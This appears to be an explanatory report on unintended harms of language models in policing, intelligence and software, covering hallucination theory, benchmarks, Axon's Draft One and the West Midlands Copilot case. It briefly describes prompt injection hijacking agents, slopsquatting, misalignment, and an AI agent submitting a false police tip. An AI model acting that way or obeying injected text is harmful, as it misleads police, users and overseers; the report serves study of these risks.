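# Unintended harms of large language models in security contexts: biased information, hallucination and cybersecurity weaknesses

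## What counts as an unintended harm, and what is a security context?

A program that drafts police reports in Utah produced one saying that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* (2026). The error was unintended and did not result from an attack on the program.

Unintended harm is harm that neither a model's developer, the organisation that operates it, nor the person using it meant to cause. A security context is work where a wrong output can affect public safety, national defence, criminal justice or the protection of computer systems. Large language models (LLMs) now help to write police reports, intelligence summaries and a great deal of new software. They can produce absurd errors and plausible ones in the same fluent prose, but plausible errors, such as an invented witness or a time that is wrong by an hour, are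 much harder to catch.

An unintended harm can still be someone's fault. A police force that buys a report-writing tool and never tests it may well be negligent, even though it wanted accurate reports. Calling something a harm also requires a comparison. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats harm as a worsening from some baseline. For biased behaviour, it highlights examples where someone ends up worse off than they would have been without AI. People wrote flawed police reports long before LLMs existed, so counting a tool's errors is not enough to show whether it made matters worse.

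### How a language model produces text

An LLM is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and then train further to follow instructions. In the first stage, called pre-training, the developer compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network to improve later predictions. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

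Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues (2023) describe text generation as a loop in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, written for Swiss cyber-defence staff. Given some starting text (the prompt), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate rule then picks one token, which is added to the prompt, and the calculation repeats. A common rule draws at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. The output therefore varies from run to run when many continuations are plausible, but is nearly always the same when only one is.

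No step in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. If a draft begins "The suspect fled in a", the model will continue it whether or not the recording mentions a vehicle. In 2023, Kucharavy and colleagues recommended, as a rule of thumb, never assuming that generated text is factually correct. Models have become more accurate since then, but they still generate text with the same loop.

Pre-training alone produces something close to autocomplete. Developers then train the model on examples of good responses, and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass an automated check. Many recent models also generate intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. The product that an officer or analyst uses combines one or more models with an interface, filters and links to other software.

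Retrieval and tool use are two additions to language models that matter especially for security work. Retrieval fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the prompt for the model to use in its answer. This makes answers more current and false statements less frequent, though some remain. It also brings in text that a stranger may have written. A model that acts through tools, for example by running code, filling in forms or changing files, is called an agent. An agent's error can take effect before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot's false statement does damage only once somebody believes it and acts on it. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes how Claude, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives.

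### Hallucination, information bias and cybersecurity weakness

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. NIST prefers the word "confabulation", partly because some commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to software. NIST's definition is also wider than everyday use, covering output that departs from the material in the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output in the same exchange, as well as confident falsehoods. The wider definition suits police work because a summary of an interview is faulty if it contains a fact that the witness never mentioned, even if the fact is true.

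Information bias is a systematic tilt in what a model says, leaves out or recommends, as opposed to random error. Suppose a model summarises a thousand witness statements and gets the attacker's height wrong in fifty. The model is unreliable if those errors scatter in both directions, but biased if it overstates the height whenever the witness comes from one part of town. Nobody could detect that bias from a single summary. A summary can also be biased by what it omits, even if every sentence in it is true. *Securing Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, lists political, geographic and gender bias, as well as implicit biases that persist in models that pass explicit tests.

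The term cybersecurity weakness covers two situations. An LLM may write code that contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. Or an organisation may give attackers a new way in by connecting a model to its data and tools. The main example of this is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction, against its user's wishes.

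The three kinds of harm overlap. For example, a software package that a model invents is a hallucination, but it can also become a cybersecurity weakness.

### Where a wrong output costs most

The security contexts here are policing, intelligence and defence, and software and cyber defence. In policing, a report can influence whether a prosecutor charges someone. For defence, Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, argue that nearly every civilian task has a national-security counterpart and that the setting changes how much each flaw matters. Their example is automatic summarisation, a routine office task. If the summaries inform senior commanders during an armed conflict, a hallucination may be catastrophic. Prompt injection is likewise more serious when a model has access to classified files.

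Military and intelligence organisations were already testing and using generative AI. A US Pacific Air Forces team had built a prototype that summarised incoming mission reports for commanders, work that otherwise took several operators and weeks of labour. Thousands of analysts across the eighteen US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a Central Intelligence Agency tool that summarises openly available material. Other services were more cautious. The US Space Force temporarily banned generative AI for official purposes in October 2023, citing the protection of sensitive data rather than the risk of false output. Organisations adopt such tools to save time, but the tools save time because people no longer read all of the underlying reports, and those readers would have noticed a report the tool had invented.

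Software differs from the other contexts because the person using the model may have no security role. A programmer building a payroll page is not doing security work in the ordinary sense, but a vulnerability in that page exposes everyone whose salary it handles.

### Who wanted the harm?

Harms in these settings fall into three classes, according to who, if anyone, wanted them.

- Harm with no adversary. Developer, operator and user all wanted a good result, and no outsider interfered. The frog in the Utah report belongs here.
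- Exploited weakness. Nobody intended the flaw, but an attacker uses it on purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe instructions hidden in a website that "hijack" an agent while it works on an honest errand for its user.
- Deliberate misuse. The person using the model wants the harm that follows. An officer of the Derbyshire police in England is under criminal investigation over claims of using AI to fabricate evidence, as Beschizza (2026), in *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*, relays from the BBC. That is an allegation, not a finding.

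The Derbyshire and Utah cases both concern false material in police work. Someone reading the file might not be able to tell an honest error from a planted one, so intent has to be established from evidence about the people involved.

A flaw can also move from one class to another. Suppose a developer asks a model for code and gets a line that installs a package with a plausible name that no one has ever published. The installation fails and the developer loses ten minutes, but no adversary is involved. Then an attacker notices that models tend to produce this name and publishes a malicious package under it, a practice known as slopsquatting. When the next developer runs the same line, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. The model's output is identical in both cases, but the attacker's publication of the package has turned a harm with no adversary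 into an exploited weakness.

Sorting harms by intent is useful because the remedies differ. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on AI that matches highly skilled people across most mental work, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) group risks partly by which actor has bad intent. Against misuse, they propose restricting access, monitoring users and training models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal would not have prevented the frog error in the police report, because the request for the report was legitimate. For mistakes with no adversary, they recommend ordinary safety engineering: better models, staged release, automatic checks on an AI system's actions, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

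Shah and colleagues leave mistakes outside the scope of their paper because they think such practices work well enough. But they consider only harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly. A wrongful arrest or a breached hospital network falls far below that threshold, so their confidence is little evidence of how often these smaller mistakes will happen.

They also recognise misalignment, in which the AI system is itself the adversary and "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend. They deliberately define "knowingly" broadly. A test that considers only what people wanted would class this as harm with no adversary and leave open what, if anything, the model knew.

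### Earlier classifications

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, examined the prevailing division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. They describe misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harms that arise when systems behave in unintended ways. Their standard example of an accident was a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings.

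Two years later, researchers at DeepMind drew a similar line for language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas and separated "Misinformation Harms" from "Malicious Uses". Bad legal advice from a model falls under misinformation, while a disinformation campaign falls under malicious use, although the text could be the same in both. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used a revised 2022 version as its starting framework.

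Weidinger and colleagues compiled their list between autumn 2020 and summer 2021 and called it a snapshot. Its treatment of software is dated. Only one of the 21 headings mentions code, and it concerns help with cyberattacks, weapons and other malicious uses. No heading covers insecure code that a model writes for a well-meaning programmer. The list also leaves out risks that depend on specific applications, and security contexts largely involve such risks.

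NIST's guide, from July 2024, comes closer. Among its twelve risks are four separate entries that bear on security work:

- confabulation;
- harmful bias and homogenization, which includes unequal performance across groups or languages;
- information integrity, which covers both misinformation that people spread unintentionally and disinformation that they spread on purpose;
- information security, which covers easier hacking as well as attacks on AI systems themselves.

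In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the risks by source, with confabulation and harmful bias under malfunction, and information integrity and information security under misuse. This grouping fits NIST's definitions badly. An unintentionally false sentence in an intelligence summary originates as a malfunction, but once it circulates it becomes an information integrity problem, which falls under misuse. NIST concedes that some risks cut across the groups.

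The 2026 safety report uses nearly the same three groups (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks). It fills one gap by counting flawed code as a malfunction, but creates another by omitting bias, because that edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report covers prompt injection in a box in its chapter on unintended failures and refers readers to the chapter on cyberattacks. This placement is awkward but typical, since none of the lists from DeepMind, NIST and the safety report has a separate heading for exploited weaknesses.

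### Harms with no single culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mainly wanted to show what the terms "accident" and "misuse" leave out. Both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the component that failed. Often the causes lie further back, in the incentives and competitive pressures everyone worked under. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call looking at these earlier causes a structural perspective, and compare it to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche.

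Their best evidence is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off, which a better vision system would not have changed. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

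A structural harm can also occur when nothing fails. Some historians hold that European railways helped bring about the First World War even though they ran as designed, because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still dispute that account, so it serves here as an illustration rather than proof. NIST describes a pattern closer to LLMs, called algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model for important decisions and so become liable to the same failures at the same time. Each police force or ministry may be choosing sensibly when it picks the most accurate model on the market, but if they all pick the same one, they lose the protection of making different mistakes.

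Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether the risk would fall if one person behaved differently. If it would hardly change, the cause is structural, and punishing that person will not prevent the next case. Applied strictly, though, the test rarely gives a clear answer, because most real failures combine carelessness with bad incentives and sometimes with malice. It is therefore better to ask about structural causes in any case than to treat them as a fourth class beside the three based on intent. For example, an officer who signs a machine-written report without reading it is responsible for that mistake. But if his department bought the tool to save writing time and gave him no time to check the drafts, his replacement will probably sign the next one unread too.

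## Why do language models state false things with confidence?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, none of them in the right season.

The paper, most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, argues that pre-training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

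### A lower bound on false statements

Some false statements come from false training data. Kalai and colleagues set that cause aside by assuming training text with no errors in it, and prove that a model will usually produce errors anyway. Their proof compares generating text with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given a statement, decide whether it is valid. Any language model can do this second task, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can count as valid whatever scores above a cutoff. A model that sorts statements badly must also generate bad ones:

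err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- err is the probability that a statement the model generates belongs to E.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the model's error rate on Is-It-Valid. Half the test statements come from the (error-free) training distribution and half are random picks from E. The model counts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
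- δ measures miscalibration. Take every statement above the cutoff, add up the probability the model gives them, and do the same with the training distribution. δ is the gap between the two totals.

Suppose a model has to state one person's birthday, which was not in its training sample, and assigns equal probability to 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are false. Each has a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as false. This is wrong only for the valid date, but that date makes up half the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. By the bound, err is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

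Pre-training tends to keep δ small because it favors changes that improve the model's predictions. If a model gave the statements above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would be such a change. The resulting model is like a weather forecaster whose predictions of a 30% chance of rain are followed by rain about 30% of the time. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with dates. It is large for a yes-or-no question, which makes the bound uninformative, so the paper treats multiple choice separately.

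The wording of an answer does not show the probability the model assigned to it. A model that gives a date a 1 in 365 chance still outputs the date alone, in the same form as a date that appeared ten thousand times in its training data.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can work one out from the others. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper derives a bound from something one could in principle count, the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

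err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With 364 wrong dates and a billion training examples, the second and third terms together come to about one percentage point. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least 19% or so of birthday questions wrong.

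Singletons provide an estimate of how often a question will concern something absent from the training data altogether. The argument does not assume that one exposure is too few for a model to memorise a fact. It goes back to Alan Turing: if many of the species in a naturalist's notebook appear there only once, there are probably many more that the naturalist has not met yet. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier form of the result, without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

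Singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, do not explain every hallucination. Books and articles are mentioned many times online, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*, that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. Language models are also poorly suited to some spelling tasks. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and not as letters. Models also repeat errors from their training text, and no model can reliably answer computationally intractable questions, such as what an encrypted message says.

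### Why tests reward a guess

Everything above describes models that have only been pre-trained. Further training considerably reduces false statements, and could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests works against this.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess then costs nothing, however unlikely it is to be right. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1, while abstention (declining to answer) scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score of answering is

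c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from guessing, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong marking the same guess is worth +0.6.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 60% confidence | Better choice |
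|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave at most partial credit. This kind of marking can rank a less trustworthy model higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question, but it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

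In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive directly, using four leading models of late 2025. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The shares below follow from the paper's mean scores and are subject to rounding.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | No answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
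| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two-thirds, but it would also have lowered GPT-5's rank on an accuracy leaderboard. When the researchers included the marking scheme in each question, which they call an open rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. The models adjusted how often they abstained, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so a program that always declined to answer would have scored higher.

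The experiment provides good evidence that accuracy scores penalise a working remedy, but weaker evidence that they are why hallucination persists, because it did not involve training models or observing how developers choose between them. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

### Error rates in late 2026

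*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses but not declining to answer. It asks difficult factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. The rate is therefore different from the share of a model's answers that are false.

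Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions right and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67. It therefore gets about 12% wrong and declines or partly answers the remaining 9%. So when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. This hallucination rate is only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. But Gemini's net score is no higher than 64, so it got at most about two-thirds of the questions right. Out of a hundred questions, it gives between one and four false answers and leaves about a third or more without a full answer. Which model is preferable depends on whether a false answer does more harm than a missing one.

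Models have improved fast on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The October 2026 edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 probably understates the progress. Much of that progress comes from greater accuracy, not from declining to answer when uncertain. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the then-record score of Claude Fable 5 to its accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5 shows the difference more clearly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points above its predecessor overall, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points, to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain.

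None of these figures predicts how many false sentences a police report will contain. The questions are deliberately hard, and none of the six fields is policing or intelligence. The test also measures what a model has retained from training, whereas an officer's drafting tool works mostly from a recording supplied to it.

### Errors in using a source

A model can have the correct fact in its prompt and still get it wrong. It may misread a document, for example by taking a figure from the neighbouring row of a table. It may cite a real document that does not support its claim. It may also add detail to a summary, for example by writing that a man forced the door of a house when the witness said only that he entered.

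The generation loop makes such slips unsurprising. A document in the prompt changes which words are likely to come next, but it does not restrict the model to what the document contains. If burglary reports usually mention a forced door, "forced" remains a likely word even if the document does not mention one. Researchers often call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. An added detail like the forced door fits neither label well, because it contradicts nothing and might be true, but it falls under NIST's wider definition of confabulation. The singleton rate does not predict these errors, because they do not depend on how often a fact appeared in training.

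*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring them, although it does not target hallucination specifically. Most of its 544 questions supply everything needed for the answer, often in a picture. For example, a model might have to count the mugs that have no steam or say which way an arrow points. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

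On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family as right only if a model answered each of its four variants correctly four times in a row. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked first on AA-Omniscience, came ninth with 73.7%, so remembering facts and reading reliably seem to be different skills.

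Some drop is expected because a model must get all sixteen answers right to complete a family. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would complete only about 61% of families. The real figures are higher because errors cluster. Averaged over all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Asking again may reveal an inconsistent answer, but it will not help with a question the model always gets wrong.

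Visual errors, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that had changed. Such errors are a concern for anyone who uses a model to summarise an unusual case. An AI judge found some expression of doubt in only 39% of the failures it examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. The judge did not check correct answers for doubt, so we cannot tell from these results whether a hedge is a useful sign of error.

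These numbers exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. People also made mistakes. Individual human raters, working without tools, answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time. On a larger draft set, three of four raters named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. The benchmark does show that a high score on single tries is weak evidence of reliability in work that a model must get right every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the related point that an absence of observed failures in alignment testing does not establish reliability across settings.

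### What retrieval, reasoning and abstention can fix

Retrieval can fill gaps in a model's memory. If the search finds a document that states a person's birthday, the model no longer has to guess it. But Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing, a model that training has rewarded for guessing still tends to guess. Retrieval also gives the model more text to misread, and it doesn't fix counting errors.

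Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, helps when the answer can be worked out. DeepSeek-R1 correctly counts the D in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word letter by letter. On Humanity's First Exam, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If a model misses an object in a photograph, further steps will usually start from the same mistake. Reasoning also cannot supply an arbitrary fact that is in neither the training data nor the prompt. Models do not always follow their own steps, either. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures on simple text procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the failures, the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one.

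Training a model to abstain can prevent false statements whatever their cause, provided that the model can detect its own uncertainty. There is some evidence that it can, since earlier research found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is right. However, a model trained this way answers fewer questions, as the SimpleQA experiment showed, and it still makes false statements when it is confident but wrong. Abstention also suits direct questions better than long documents. In a two-page report, the model has to recognize that one detail is doubtful and leave it out while writing the rest.

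### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several writers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. This is trivially true of most models, because a model that gives every possible sentence some probability above zero will eventually produce a false one. It is more useful to ask how often a model produces false sentences.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the stronger claim that no system can avoid hallucinating. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the program is badly calibrated, with a large δ. Their theorem therefore implies unavoidable errors only for calibrated models, which pre-training tends to produce.

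That settles the logical point, but such a program is not much use. A model with broad knowledge would have to abstain exactly when its answer would be false, which requires distinguishing valid answers from invalid ones, the Is-It-Valid task again. As long as it makes mistakes on that task, it will give some false answers and withhold some true ones. GPT-5 with the safeguard still gave a wrong answer to 14% of all the questions, about a quarter of those it answered, and withheld enough correct answers to lose 7 points of accuracy. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper, presents penalties for errors as a way to eliminate hallucinations. Penalties can make a model more cautious, but they cannot by themselves enable it to identify which of its confident answers are false.

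Theorists find a similar tension in a more abstract setting, where an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must keep producing new strings that belong to it. Earlier results showed that for broad classes of languages, an algorithm must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the valid range. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) adds that for some collections of languages, no algorithm can succeed with only a finite number of errors, but one can if errors may continue forever at a restricted rate. For other collections, no algorithm can succeed whatever error rate is allowed. These theorems concern formal languages and don't predict how often a particular product will make up facts.

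Someone has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, so no single penalty suits every use, and users rarely state one. A police force could reasonably want t = 0.9 or higher for names and times, but its drafts would then have gaps that officers would have to fill by going back to the recording.

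## What happens when invented facts enter police work?

A false statement in police work does little harm if somebody catches it in time. In October 2025, nobody at West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, England, caught a reference to an invented football match before it reached the group advising on whether Israeli fans could attend a different match.

### The West Midlands case

Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The force recommended giving the visiting club no tickets, and the city council's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events, agreed. After heavy public criticism, the home secretary asked Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the evidence behind the recommendation. Cooke gave his preliminary views in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), after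 collecting about 200 documents and holding 20 interviews.

In a written report of 24 October, the force said Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. One interviewee told the inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors that the force used no AI in preparing the report, and he repeated this to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026. He later wrote to the committee to correct his evidence, acknowledging that the match had come from Copilot.

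The force did not cite the invented match when the group first advised excluding the fans. The group confirmed that advice on 16 October, eight days before the written report, after an oral briefing that contained none of the report's errors. However, Cooke thought the commanders would already have had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose what to recommend. The group's chair also intended to rely on the written report to consider the question afresh. The false match may therefore have helped to keep the ban in place, but Cooke does not estimate how much weight anyone gave it.

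He listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only one, the invented match, to AI. The other seven concerned disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Four of those seven show the pattern.

| What the force reported | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
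| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention a single report of an assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

These errors all exaggerate the disorder or the fans' part in it, and the one about the river reverses who did what to whom. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what people already expect. He saw no sign of malign intent by any individual officer.

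Some of the material in the report also never passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, which could have checked it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke could not establish what the Dutch police had originally told the force. Nobody recorded the video meeting on 1 October, and the West Midlands officer who attended it disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

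The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, had made no findings as of its last update on 26 August 2026. It is investigating former chief constable Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC sees an indication that Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, but it stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow. The IOPC says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but given Cooke's dates, the briefing can have done so only when the group considered the question a second time.

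### How Draft One turns a recording into a report

As far as Cooke could establish, Copilot contributed one claim to the Birmingham report. Draft One, from the US body-camera maker Axon, writes the whole first draft of a police report. Axon announced it in spring 2024, and hundreds of US police departments now use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) estimates that officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports, which explains the tool's appeal.

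Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man’s Hand*, describe how the product worked when they tested it:

1. The officer's body camera records the incident, and Axon's software converts the audio into a transcript.
2. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest.
3. Draft One sends the transcript and these details to a language model, along with instructions that Axon has written. In 2024 the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.
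4. The model generates a narrative in a standard order: date, time and officer, then the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted, and the grounds for suspicion.
5. The officer edits the draft, acknowledges that AI generated it and confirms that it is accurate.

The draft is ready within five minutes of the end of an incident, according to Police Magazine. It contains placeholders in square brackets for the officer to deal with.

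Errors can enter before the language model writes anything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One used only the recorded speech, not the video. If an officer sees a knife on a table but does not mention it aloud, it will not appear in the transcript. EFF reported that a deputy chief in Anchorage, Alaska, made the same complaint after his department tried the tool. Officers can compensate by describing aloud what they see and do, as the training video taught them to in the trial by Adams and colleagues.

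Transcription is another weak point. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that transcription accuracy dropped in chaotic, high-stakes scenes, which are often where the exact words matter most. When two speech-recognition models transcribed the same body-camera footage, between a third and two-fifths of the content of one transcript was missing from the other, depending on the direction of the comparison. This measures how much the transcripts differed, not their error rate, because they were compared with each other rather than with a correct version. It still shows how much the raw material for a report can depend on the choice of software.

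The language model then has to turn a messy conversation into a continuous story. For the reasons given in the previous section, it may attribute a remark to the wrong speaker or add a detail that usually appears in such reports. It may also include unrelated speech, which is how a Utah report came to say that an officer had turned into a frog. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a sergeant in Heber City explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background.

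### Plausible errors

No supervisor would approve the frog report, so it was unlikely to hurt anyone. The same blog contrasts it with a report that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had only reached "toward" it. "Into" suggests that he was going for a gun, and could help to justify a search, a charge or a shooting. A reviewer who has only the text has no reason to question either word.

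In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, found a Draft One narrative that placed an officer at a crime scene where he had not been, Criminal Legal News reports. The county's chief deputy prosecutor warned that the consequences would be devastating if an officer testified to such an error. His office stopped accepting AI-assisted narratives.

Fradella and White describe a more serious error in an Australian test, which the country's ABC News reported in October 2026. Police ran Draft One on a past case involving a person with a hidden firearm, and the draft stated that this person had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". The transcriber may have dropped the "no", or the language model may have misread a correct transcript. The officer caught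 the error during a test, so it affected no one, but a reported threat to kill, combined with a hidden gun, could change a decision about arrest or bail.

One draft cannot show how often this happens, and people make the same kind of mistake. The West Midlands report said Maccabi fans had thrown people into a river, when a Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, and Cooke did not trace that reversal to AI. The Australian error is troubling because the draft came from a recording in which the woman denied the threats. Anyone who knew it was based on a recording might reasonably have trusted the draft more than an officer's memory.

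Such errors can also get far into a criminal case before anyone tests them. Fradella and White point out that nearly all criminal convictions in the US come from guilty pleas. Prosecutors rely on the police report when they decide what to charge and negotiate the plea, so it is often the main account of events in the case. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up the trial at which a lawyer could have questioned the officer about the report.

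### Does it save time?

Axon launched Draft One with a striking figure from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said it had cut the time they spent writing reports by 82%. That number came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*

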